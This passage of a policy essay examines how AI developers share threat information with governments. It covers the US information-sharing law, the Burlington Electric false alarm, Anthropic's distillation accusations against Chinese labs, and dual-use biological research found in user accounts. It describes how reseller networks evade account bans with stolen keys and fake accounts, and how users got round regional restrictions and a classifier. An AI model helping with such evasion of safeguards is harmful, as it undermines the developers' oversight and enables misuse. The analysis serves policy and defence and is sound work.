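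The conclusion about the sponsor is an inference, while most of the act's list describes things an investigator can observe. The act's protection matters little in practice if the developer names only a foreign government, since few laws forbid a company to tell US officials what it suspects about one. The protection is more important if the developer names a private contractor, which could sue for defamation if wrongly accused. The developer would then have to convince a court that its inference was a cyber threat indicator.

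The act lets the government use a shared indicator to stop a bioweapon attack or a murder, but a company cannot rely on the act to share evidence of either unless the plan involves hacking. Other rules determine when a developer may disclose chats to the police. Under some proposals, a government centre on AI threats would receive reports of biological cases.

The act does not specifically address AI, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said that the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share. He would still like Congress to add distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs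 without permission.

### Lapses and short extensions

Congress gave the act a life of ten years and then failed to agree on a long-term renewal. It has kept the law going through spending bills, with two gaps:

- The act expired on 30 September 2025.
- Congress revived it on 12 November, until 30 January 2026.
- It lapsed again on 30 January.
- On 3 February, Congress extended it to 30 September 2026.
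- A further stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

The six-week gap in 2025 began soon after Anthropic finished investigating GTG-1002 and ended the day before the company published its findings. If Anthropic was still sending indicators to its partners in October, it did so while the act was not in force. Information that companies shared before the act expired kept its protection. One of the renewal bills from that autumn would also have protected information shared during the gap.

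Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's Homeland Security committee, has blocked a long-term extension. He wants Congress to add an amendment that would stop the government from pressing companies to restrict speech, and gave the example of "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters". His complaint is mainly about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a part of DHS that has the same initials as the act. Under President Biden, the agency tried to influence how social media companies handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency.

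Peters has a point, since the act already excludes protected speech from its definition of a threat. But that definition limits only what companies can share under the act, and would not stop an official from calling a company about a user's opinions. Paul's amendment addresses that gap, although Congress could close it in a separate law without letting the current act expire.

On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the cyber threat-sharing law into the annual defence bill. They argued that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want the law's protections to last through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law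 through defense authorization*). The House version of the bill contained a ten-year extension, but the Senate version did not. The Trump administration also wants a renewal without added conditions.

On 8 December 2026, three days before the deadline, House leaders introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Congress had not yet passed it. A longer renewal looks more likely in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul gives up the chair. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat Matishak expects to succeed him, co-sponsored one of Peters's bills to extend the act for ten years.

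It is unclear how much damage the uncertainty has done. The Congressional Research Service warned that the market for cyber security services "may collapse" without the act. Daniel, whose members share information every day, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change", but that the uncertainty might be discouraging organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Companies that expected Congress to revive the law within weeks had little reason to end their agreements, so the short gaps are a poor guide to what would happen if the law expired permanently. AI developers are relatively new to this kind of sharing and may be among the organisations that hesitate to share.

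### Automated Indicator Sharing

DHS set up Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 to carry out the act. Companies and agencies sign an agreement and connect a server that exchanges indicators with the government's server. The indicators are in a machine-readable format, so security equipment can block a malicious domain without waiting for anyone to read a report. Membership is free, and some foreign governments and companies take part.

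DHS's inspector general, an internal watchdog, collected the programme's figures in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
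| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The volume depends heavily on a few contributors. It collapsed in 2022 mainly because one federal agency stopped participating, and The Record reports that the agency had unspecified security concerns. Most of the recovery in 2024 came from a single cyber security company that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. If the company left, the total could fall as sharply as in 2022.

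AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, which came to roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. CyberScoop pointed out that the cost per organisation is lower, because some participants are industry centres that may have hundreds of members. The inspector general blamed the fall in participant numbers partly on the agency's failure to recruit.

Official reviews of the wider system are more favourable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that the act had "positively contributed" to sharing, and noted that companies previously had no readily available way to share threat information. Inspectors general from seven departments and offices found that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024, according to the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) from IC OIG,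 the inspector general's office for the intelligence agencies. But the Treasury and ODNI did not use AIS to receive indicators, and DHS stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because it decided the results did not justify the cost.

None of this shows how many attacks the programme prevented. The number of indicators is a poor measure of that, since a million outdated addresses may be less useful than one that an attacker is using today. In 2022, DHS OIG found "limited progress" on the quality of the information. For its 2025 review, it approached 135 participants, but only 10 gave any feedback. They called AIS useful, but they may well have been the most enthusiastic participants.

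The inspectors general also found no known harm to anyone's privacy, which is somewhat reassuring because the act requires them to look for it. But a person whose details a company wrongly shared would probably never find out, and so could not complain. For its part of the review, DHS OIG picked 34 of the more than 11 million indicators and defensive measures that AIS carried in those two years, and a sample that small could easily miss an occasional mistake. AIS mostly carries technical data, so its record offers little guidance on what would happen if AI developers began to send excerpts from conversations.

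### The Burlington Electric false alarm

An accurate indicator can still lead people to the wrong conclusion. On 29 December 2016, DHS and the FBI published a report on Russian hacking, which they called Grizzly Steppe. They included malware signatures and network addresses that they associated with the hackers. Officials shared such indicators with executives in 16 industries, according to the Kleinman Center's *The Utility Cyber Attack that Wasn't, for Now*. The Burlington Electric Department, a Vermont utility, added the indicators to its security system that night.

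The next morning, an employee signed in to a Yahoo email account on a work laptop. The laptop contacted one of the listed addresses and the system raised an alert. Staff took the laptop off the network and told the federal authorities, which was sensible given how little they knew.

By that evening, the Washington Post had published a story headlined "Russian hackers penetrated U.S. electricity grid through a utility in Vermont" (Snopes). A Vermont congressman called the incident an attack and said it showed that Russian hacking was "systemic, relentless, predatory" (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *Russia-linked malware found on U.S. electric company's laptop*). The Burlington Electric Department (2016) said the laptop was not connected to the systems that run the grid and called reports of a breach false. The Post later acknowledged that it had "incorrectly" reported a penetration of the grid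 (Rappler).

The utility had made a smaller mistake of its own when it announced that it had found the Grizzly Steppe malware on the laptop. Its system had only detected a connection to an address. The security company PSafe wrote that the address was only occasionally associated with malicious activity and that traffic to it was not unusual. Investigators found other malicious software on the laptop, but nothing linking it to Russia. By 3 January, federal authorities had told the utility that it was unclear whether the threat came from Russia, according to Connecticut Public (2016).

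People had made a series of increasingly strong claims from a single match:

1. Russian hackers had used the address.
2. A laptop at the utility had contacted it.
3. The laptop contained the hackers' malware.
4. Russian hackers had attacked the utility.
5. They had penetrated the electricity grid.

The alert supported only the second claim. The first came from the government and may well have been true. The third and fourth needed evidence from the laptop, which nobody had yet examined properly. The fifth was false because the laptop was not connected to the grid.

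Even if the government is right that Russian hackers used an address, how much a match proves depends on how often computers that haven't been hacked contact it too. Suppose that Russian hackers have broken into 10 out of a million office computers, and that all 10 contact an address on the government's list. If 1% of the other computers also contact it during ordinary use of the web, a search will produce about 10,000 matches, of which one in a thousand is an intrusion. If the hackers control the address and only one of the other computers contacts it, the search will produce 11 matches, and 10 will be intrusions.

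Someone who receives only the address and the label "Russian" cannot tell which case applies. The sender should also explain when the attackers used the address, whether ordinary services share it, and what the recipient should check before treating a match as an intrusion. The sender could have left out the attribution to Russia, because the utility did not need it to isolate a laptop.

AI developers have to be especially careful when they share addresses taken from conversations. A hacker's chat log may contain the addresses of the hacker's own server and the intended victims, as well as some that the model invented. If a developer shared them all as indicators, companies that trusted the list might block a victim's website or report its owner as an attacker. Automatic sharing would spread the mistake quickly. The US Department of Energy, for example, uses software that downloads indicators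 and redistributes them across the department without waiting for a person to check them, according to IC OIG.

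## Chinese AI companies accused of copying Claude

Anthropic has also accused seven Chinese AI companies of secretly using Claude to train their own models. In the espionage cases it reported attacks on other organisations, but here it is the victim. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and the US government could respond to its reports with sanctions or export controls.

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model to imitate a strong "teacher" model's answers to a large number of questions. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and some also distil competitors' models. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies" (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding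 to AI Distillation Without Panic*). Anthropic objects to distillation that is covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale.

### How resellers hide the customer

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so Chinese labs generally reach it through proxy resellers, also called "transfer stations". These resellers use stolen API keys or thousands of accounts opened with false identities and stolen credit cards. Anthropic sees the reseller's accounts and network addresses instead of the customer's, and when it bans one account, the reseller moves the traffic to another. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers.

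Many of the resellers' customers may just be programmers who want to use Claude. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them, so a lab can train on Claude's answers without sending Claude a request. Anthropic found that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought transcripts from such vendors. In a case like that, the person who used the account may know nothing about the company that trained on the answers.

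### The accusations

Anthropic published its first accusations on 23 February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

In its September report, Anthropic described further campaigns by those three companies and four others:

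| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | What Anthropic says the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | Answered its own customers with Claude and saved some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Much the same as Moonshot |
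| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Collected Claude's reasoning, and used Claude to clean and grade training data |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Fed its own users' conversations to Claude |
| SenseTime | no figure | no dates | Bought transcripts from vendors |
| MiniMax | no figure | no dates | Ran a reseller through a shell company |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

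Anthropic had given a much lower figure for Alibaba in a June letter to US senators. It told them that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after the period it covered. Even at the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, those would have taken at least 41 days. Alibaba may have kept up nearly that pace until the end of July, or Anthropic may have attributed older traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter. Anthropic did not explain the difference.

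### What supports "high confidence"

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to specific companies with high confidence both times. In February it cited network addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a request), infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that had seen the same actors. Anthropic used metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. An impostor could have planted such details, but would have had to run millions of exchanges to frame Moonshot convincingly.

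The evidence against MiniMax included timing that matched its public product plans. Anthropic also observed that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. This is consistent with trying to copy the best model available, but other heavy users also switch quickly, so Anthropic's case depends more on the metadata and infrastructure evidence.

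Anthropic published less about its methods in September, although its descriptions suggest that it could often identify the company from the requests themselves. Alibaba, for example, used Claude to help develop its internal systems for building models, and those requests presumably contained code that an outsider would not have. The public evidence linking the reseller to MiniMax is weaker. Anthropic said that the service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and took this as a sign that MiniMax had set it up to harvest conversations. But any reseller might leave out Chinese models, since people in China can use them without a reseller. Anthropic also acknowledged that the shell company had no obvious links to MiniMax, so it must have other grounds for connecting them.

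When companies share accounts, it is harder to determine how many exchanges each one made than to identify which companies were involved. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to a second pool, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Suppose investigators can tie 2 million of a reseller's 10 million exchanges to one lab and 1 million to another, but cannot identify the customers behind the rest. The first lab's total could be anywhere from 2 million to 9 million. Anthropic did not explain how it divided the traffic in shared accounts. Anthropic may be certain that Alibaba distilled Claude but much less certain that Alibaba was behind all 151 million exchanges.

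### Partial support from US agencies

In September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused six companies of distilling American models, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. Anthropic's list included all of these companies except StepFun, as well as Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies did not name.

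The advisory supports Anthropic's account, but how independent the advisory is remains unclear. Anthropic had been sending technical indicators to "relevant authorities" since at least February, so the agencies may have relied partly on its evidence. The agencies list the models and abilities that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied, but do not explain how they know.

The agencies also seem to have been careless with dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. As written, this cannot be right, because the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1 came out in January. The agencies may have had later DeepSeek models in mind.

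The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. A White House official made the same accusation in July, as Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. In its September account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic described the copying of its Opus models but did not mention Fable. The government may have evidence from other sources, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed the accusation about Fable.

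### What companies told Washington and how it responded

OpenAI and Google also reported distillation. OpenAI told the House select committee on China that people connected with DeepSeek had got around its access limits and used its models' outputs to build their own models, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). Lawfare reported that Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) noted that all three companies had judged the distillation a breach of their terms of service, "i.e. a contractual violation".

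The White House described it more severely the next day, 23 April. In a memorandum, its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Kratsios promised to share information about these campaigns with US companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He also said the administration would explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable.

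Congress has considered several bills. The one with the most serious consequences for accused companies is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. As its sponsors introduced it, the bill would:

- create a confidential channel through which developers could voluntarily report distillation to the Commerce Department;
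- require the government to investigate, and to publish a list of the people and companies it finds responsible;
- require officials to vote on adding companies that they identify later to the Entity List, which restricts exports to those on it;
- allow the president to freeze the property that companies found responsible hold in the United States.

In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

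Other bills focus on defence. CISA 2015 was not written with distillation in mind, so competitors who cooperate to prevent distillation may worry about antitrust law. A Senate bill would give them a legal defence if they cooperate in good faith, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). In October, members of both parties proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on distillation, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

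On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the House China committee's chairman welcomed it as closing an export control loophole and did not mention distillation. The rule is therefore not evidence that the government acted on Anthropic's reports, but it shows how much such measures can hurt a company. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses all its overseas computing.

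### Replies from China

Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered the June accusation in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. He attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance, called it an attempt to "kick away the ladder", and pointed out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Beijing rejected the US agencies' claims in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

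Tian's point about common practice is true, but it does not answer the accusation of fraud, because a lab that distils a model with its owner's permission does not need stolen credit cards. His point about motive is more serious, because Anthropic does stand to gain if others believe the accusation.

### Victim, investigator and competitor

Anthropic owns the model, holds the logs, decides who was responsible and competes with the companies it names. It also used its February findings to argue for export controls. Anthropic wrote that people wrongly took the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that the controls had failed, when much of that progress depended on copying American models, and concluded that distillation "reinforce[s] the rationale for export controls". Its claim about copying also suggests to Anthropic's customers that its cheaper rivals owe their quality to Claude.

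None of this means that the findings are false, but it affects how sure Anthropic needs to be before reporting becomes worthwhile for it. Under the earlier rule for sharing, a disinterested developer should report when p exceeds C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of a correct report and C the harm of a wrong one. Now suppose that the developer also gains G from any restriction on its rival, whether or not the accusation is true. Reporting then looks worthwhile to it when

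p > (C − G) / (B + C)

If B equals C, the disinterested threshold is 50%. If G is also half of C, the threshold falls to 25%. Fear of being caught making a false accusation raises the threshold, but only if someone can check the accusation.

The House bill would give developers unusual influence over what counts as an offence. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" to include taking a model's abilities in breach of terms, written by the developer, that forbid using the model's outputs to train another. The bill covers any foreign company that carries out such an attack, so a French start-up that trained on Claude's answers could be placed on the same list as Alibaba. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) proposes limiting the offence to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

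A good reply to the worry about Anthropic's motives is that victims of theft ordinarily report it, and nobody expects them to keep quiet because the suspect is a competitor. US law has an exception that lets a provider disclose customers' messages to protect its own rights or property. Anthropic also has evidence that nobody else could collect, so if its commercial interest disqualified it from reporting, the government would learn little about distillation.

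The government has its own reasons to want the information. Just Security argues that the government has an independent interest in keeping copied abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems. Anthropic says that copied models do not inherit Claude's safeguards against misuse.

Sokhansanj argues, however, that distillation is hard to call theft in law, because the distiller never obtains the model itself and mostly receives answers that any customer could get. He thinks the clearer offence is using false accounts to get around a ban, which may violate the US computer fraud law. Anthropic's later findings somewhat strengthen the case for calling distillation theft. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of labs obtaining a model's full hidden reasoning, but in September Anthropic reported that some had.

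When a victim reports a burglary, the police investigate, and a court hears the suspect before deciding guilt. Because Anthropic has a conflict of interest, others should likewise test its claims before punishing anyone, but the conflict does not justify withholding them.

### Other people's conversations

Anthropic's evidence includes the conversations of people who never chose to use Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's own model. Anthropic found that the relayed requests contained passwords and internal code from several large Chinese companies. Xiaomi's traffic included the names, contact details and other sensitive data of hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users came through services popular in the United States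 and Europe.

Some of the material would interest an intelligence agency for reasons unrelated to distillation. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic considers likely affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek relayed requests that exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic publicly described both cases but did not say whether it gave the underlying conversations to a government.

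The Chinese labs caused this exposure by sending their customers' data to a foreign company. Giving the conversations to a government would expose the same people again, including the person in the surveillance footage, who had no part in any of it. A report on distillation rarely needs such material, because the number of requests, their timing, the links between accounts and a few excerpts without personal details would usually be enough to show what a lab was doing. If Anthropic wants to warn a government about Chinese surveillance or Russian credentials, it should justify that disclosure separately instead of attaching the conversations to a complaint about copying.

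### How others could check the claims

An outsider could test some of the accusations. To check whether Moonshot or DeepSeek still answers customers with Claude, an auditor could send unusual, harmless phrases through the company's official service, then ask Anthropic to search its logs for them. Anthropic would not know the phrases in advance, so it could not invent a match. The auditor would have to avoid third-party services, which might themselves be relaying prompts to Claude. If the phrases did not appear in the logs, the company could still have used Claude in the past and stopped once Anthropic exposed it.

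Checking attributions that depend on metadata requires someone to inspect the logs. A government laboratory or an outside auditor could take a random sample of accounts that Anthropic had attributed to Alibaba, DeepSeek and ordinary reseller customers, remove Anthropic's labels and attribute the accounts again. The rate of disagreement would show how reliable the "high confidence" attributions are, and the number of accounts that nobody could assign would provide a margin of error for the totals. OpenAI and Google could check whether the same operators appeared in their own logs, provided they reached their conclusions before seeing Anthropic's.

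Even correctly identifying who copied Claude would not show how much the copying helped them. Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek's models were among China's best even though Anthropic had counted only 150,000 exchanges, which may be no more than ordinary industry practice. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, which weakens this example, though that total includes requests DeepSeek was relaying for customers. Sokhansanj proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, study whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities before the government adopts stronger measures, and that still makes sense.

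The accused also need a chance to respond. The House bill as introduced sets no standard of proof for the public list and gives companies no procedure for contesting their inclusion. Maldonado expects the list to be based largely on what AI companies disclose, and wants Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each name. But the bill would also forbid the government from publishing a developer's confidential information without the developer's permission, so a developer could help put a rival on the list and then keep the evidence secret. Congress could fix this by requiring the developer to agree to a public summary before the government relies on its report.

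Developers can take some measures without waiting for these checks. They need evidence of fraud to ban a reseller's accounts, but they don't need to identify the lab using them. The three US agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. An ordinary programmer who shares an account with a distiller might receive the altered answers too and, unlike someone whose account is banned, would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

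## State-linked biological research found in user accounts

Biological research is harder to judge than distillation because much of it is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A developer may know which laboratory is using its model and still not know whether the laboratory is working on a vaccine or a weapon. When Anthropic investigated distillation, it mainly had to find out which company was using the accounts, because covertly copying Claude broke its rules whatever the reason.

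### Five cases and a 30-day sweep

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. It wrote that, as far as it knew, no private company had published such evidence before. In all five cases someone had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and each had a plausible innocent explanation:

| Research | Reason for concern | Innocent explanation |
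|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | The work was to take place at a military institute | It could help with vaccines and treatments, and the applicants appeared to be civilians |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | The experiments might produce a strain that could cause a pandemic | It could help scientists recognise dangerous natural strains early |
| How pox viruses evade the immune system | The findings could also help someone strengthen a virus | The stated aim was to weaken one |
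| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Some could incapacitate people, and international assessments had raised concerns about the location | The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines |
| Redesigning toxins | The user told Claude to keep the substances vague in progress reports | Most of the targets had a medical purpose |

Claude's contribution varied by case. In the bird flu case, safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the first case, a classifier blocked the user's request for help with a grant application, but Anthropic investigated anyway because of the military connection. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and informed government authorities and the other affected AI developers, but the operator returned within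 days.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Even if one belonged to a weapons programme, a developer that reported them all as suspected weapons research would be wrong about the rest. Anthropic concluded that state-linked researchers doing significant dual-use work routinely get around its access controls, but it did not conclude that Claude was contributing to an imminent biological threat.

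### Who wrote the pox virus application, and why

The pox virus application came through the reseller account mentioned earlier, which carried tens of thousands of messages from more than a dozen customers in a few days. In about an hour, one customer used Claude to write the entire application, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, for work at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory.

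The application was good evidence of which laboratory was involved, but the account did not show who wrote it. It could have been the scientist who would run the project, a junior colleague or someone paid to write applications. Handing over the whole account would have exposed the other customers.

Knowing who wrote the application would not reveal what the research was for. The applicant wanted to find a gene that helps the virus evade the immune system and confirm that removing it weakens the virus in mice. That knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or enhance the virus's ability to evade immunity. If a vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme would submit the same application, reading it more carefully does not make either explanation more likely.

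The user's secrecy is also weak evidence. An honest scientist in a region where Anthropic does not offer Claude has to hide their location to use it, just as a weapons scientist does. The request for vagueness in the toxin case is more suspicious, but an honest scientist might make it to protect a patent or follow a funder's confidentiality rules.

A scientist may not know what their work is for. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A developer could be right that a user is honest and still be wrong about the programme the user works for.

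Suppose a developer is 80% sure which laboratory an application came from, and thinks there is a 1% chance that such a laboratory is helping a weapons programme. A report accusing the laboratory of doing so would have a 0.8% chance of being right. Identifying the laboratory with certainty would raise that only to 1%. Further investigation of the account would add little unless it uncovered evidence of what the research was for.

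### The argument for sharing early

Under the earlier rule, a developer should share a suspicion when p, the probability that it is correct, exceeds C / (B + C), where B is the benefit of a correct report and C is the harm of a wrong one. An engineered virus could kill so many people that B may be far larger than C. If B = 1,000C, the threshold is about 0.1%, and a suspicion with a 0.8% chance of being correct is well above it.

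A developer that waits for proof of intent might not get it until there is an outbreak, and even then investigators might struggle to tell a deliberate release from a natural one. A government that learns of the research years earlier can try diplomacy, restrict exports of equipment or look for evidence of a weapons programme. The developer has few options of its own, and in the first case the research continued after Anthropic banned the accounts.

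A government can also respond in ways that do little harm if the suspicion is wrong. It can improve its monitoring for a particular disease or fund a treatment, both of which also help against natural outbreaks. A developer can warn about dangerous experiments without accusing anyone of hostile intent, because a laboratory accident can cause a disaster too.

Developers usually have more time to report state-linked biological research than a hacking case, where attackers may take control of a victim's systems within hours. A research programme takes months or years, so a developer can share a general description first and add details if the recipient finds a reason for concern.

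### Objections to reporting on weak evidence

Scientists whom a developer wrongly reports could lose visas, funding or foreign collaborators without learning why. Their own governments might also punish them for discussing a state project with an American chatbot. People who summarise a report can easily drop its caveats. Anthropic did not assert that any of the scientists intended harm, but the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the company's models "to develop biological weapons". An official summarising a classified report could make the same mistake, and the scientist would have no chance to correct it.

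The harm may extend well beyond one scientist. A government that wrongly believes a rival is building biological weapons may threaten the rival or expand its own research. The mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes preceded a war. A developer's report would be only a small part of such an assessment, but C should include some allowance for this wider harm.

Another objection is that developers may end up discriminating by nationality. Anthropic searched for activity linked to adversarial states, so its sweep could not find similar work at an American or British university. Suppose that in every country 5% of virology projects look alarming, but a developer searches only the accounts of Chinese institutions. Every alarming project it finds will be Chinese, which may seem to confirm its reason for searching there.

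A developer may still have grounds to search accounts from some institutions first. If a government has good evidence that a particular institute does weapons work, a request from that institute deserves more suspicion than the same request from elsewhere. But evidence about an institute gives very little reason to suspect a Chinese student in Boston. To test whether it is treating nationalities differently, a developer could remove names and countries from a mixed sample of projects and ask its biologists which ones they would report.

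The rule can also go wrong if an imagined harm is large enough. If a developer judges a pandemic to be a million times as bad as wrongly reporting a scientist, and so sets B at a million times C, the threshold falls to one in a million, and the rule could justify reporting almost any virologist. Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed mugger promises Pascal an enormous reward for his wallet, and however unlikely Pascal thinks the promise is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile.

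The mistake is to treat the whole harm of the pandemic as the benefit of the report. The benefit is smaller:

B = H × a × r

Here H is the harm of a pandemic, a is the chance that a real weapons programme would cause one, and r is the share of that risk the report would remove. If H is 1,000,000C and a is one in a thousand, B reaches the 1,000C used above only if the report would remove the entire risk. If the report would remove 1%, B is 10C and the threshold rises to 9%, so a 0.8% suspicion would be much too weak to justify reporting.

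These numbers are guesses, and changing them can change the conclusion. If the report would remove 10% of the risk, the threshold falls to 1%. The developer should therefore look for a way to share that does less harm if the suspicion is wrong. Suppose it describes the research, the country and the type of institution, but doesn't name the laboratory or its staff. The report no longer identifies the laboratory involved, so p is 1%. If omitting the names halves the benefit, from 10C to 5C, and cuts the harm of a mistake to C/100, the threshold is only 0.2%. The developer should then send the anonymous description but not the names.

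### What a government may know that a developer does not

An intelligence service may hold intercepted messages or purchasing records, or have a source inside the laboratory. Some of what outsiders know about Biopreparat came from Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992. Alibek described scientists who learned the real purpose of their work only after they were promoted to an inner circle. Until then, they could not have revealed it in their research papers or grant applications.

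Suppose an agency holds evidence that is 100 times as likely to exist if the laboratory is helping a weapons programme as if it is not. Combined with the developer's 1% estimate, this evidence raises the probability to about 50%. The agency could also clear the laboratory if, for example, a reliable source there had described an ordinary civilian project. The developer could not settle the question this way, even with a better classifier.

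But an agency may have no information about the laboratory, in which case its failure to confirm a suspicion is no reason to drop the suspicion. The agency may also be wrong, as the Iraq estimate was. The developer cannot check classified evidence, so it needs to know at least how confident the agency is and whether the agency had information of its own.

### Proposals for a two-way channel

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share information with each other about threats, including chemical and biological ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement does not give them access to classified intelligence.

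*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an "AI Threat Fusion Center" where companies and the US government would exchange classified information. Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, wants the centre to begin with biological threats. Other proposals rely more on existing bodies, especially the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. These include *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from Georgetown University's CSET; and *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025).

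| Proposal | Who would receive information from developers | What developers would get |
|---|---|---|
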